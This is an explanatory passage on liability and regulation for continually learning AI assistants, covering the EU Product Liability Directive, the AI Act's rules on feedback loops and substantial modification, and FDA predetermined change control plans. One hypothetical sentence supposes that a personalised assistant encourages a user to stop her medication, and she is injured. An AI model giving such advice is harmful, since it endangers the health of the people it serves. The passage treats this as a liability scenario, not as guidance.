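The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Suppose Ines's adapter encourages her to stop taking her medication and she is injured in a seizure. She could claim compensation without proving that the provider was careless, but she would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The provider can't escape liability by showing that the assistant was safe at launch if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety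 update, within its control. A contract can't exclude this liability. If the provider fails to produce relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, so providers have a strong reason to keep good update records.

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific rules on continued learning, but they apply only to high-risk systems:

- Article 15(4) requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.
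- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as one.
- Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its lifetime.

An assistant for emails and travel plans isn't high-risk under the Act. The team's assistant would become high-risk if Ines's employer used it to evaluate staff or to assign tasks based on their behaviour. The high-risk duties apply to uses like these from 2 December 2027, after a postponement in July 2026. They apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

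US medical device rules offer a working example of Article 43(4)'s idea of changes defined in advance. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will train and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need one. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients, which is close to a per-user adapter.

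The FDA's rules would apply to Ines's assistant only if the provider marketed it for a medical purpose, such as detecting seizures. But any provider could write a similar plan. It might allow nightly training of a rank-8 adapter on chats, set the tests and their thresholds, and specify which failures trigger a rollback and to which version. An auditor could then check a million changing adapters against one document, even though nobody could examine each of them.
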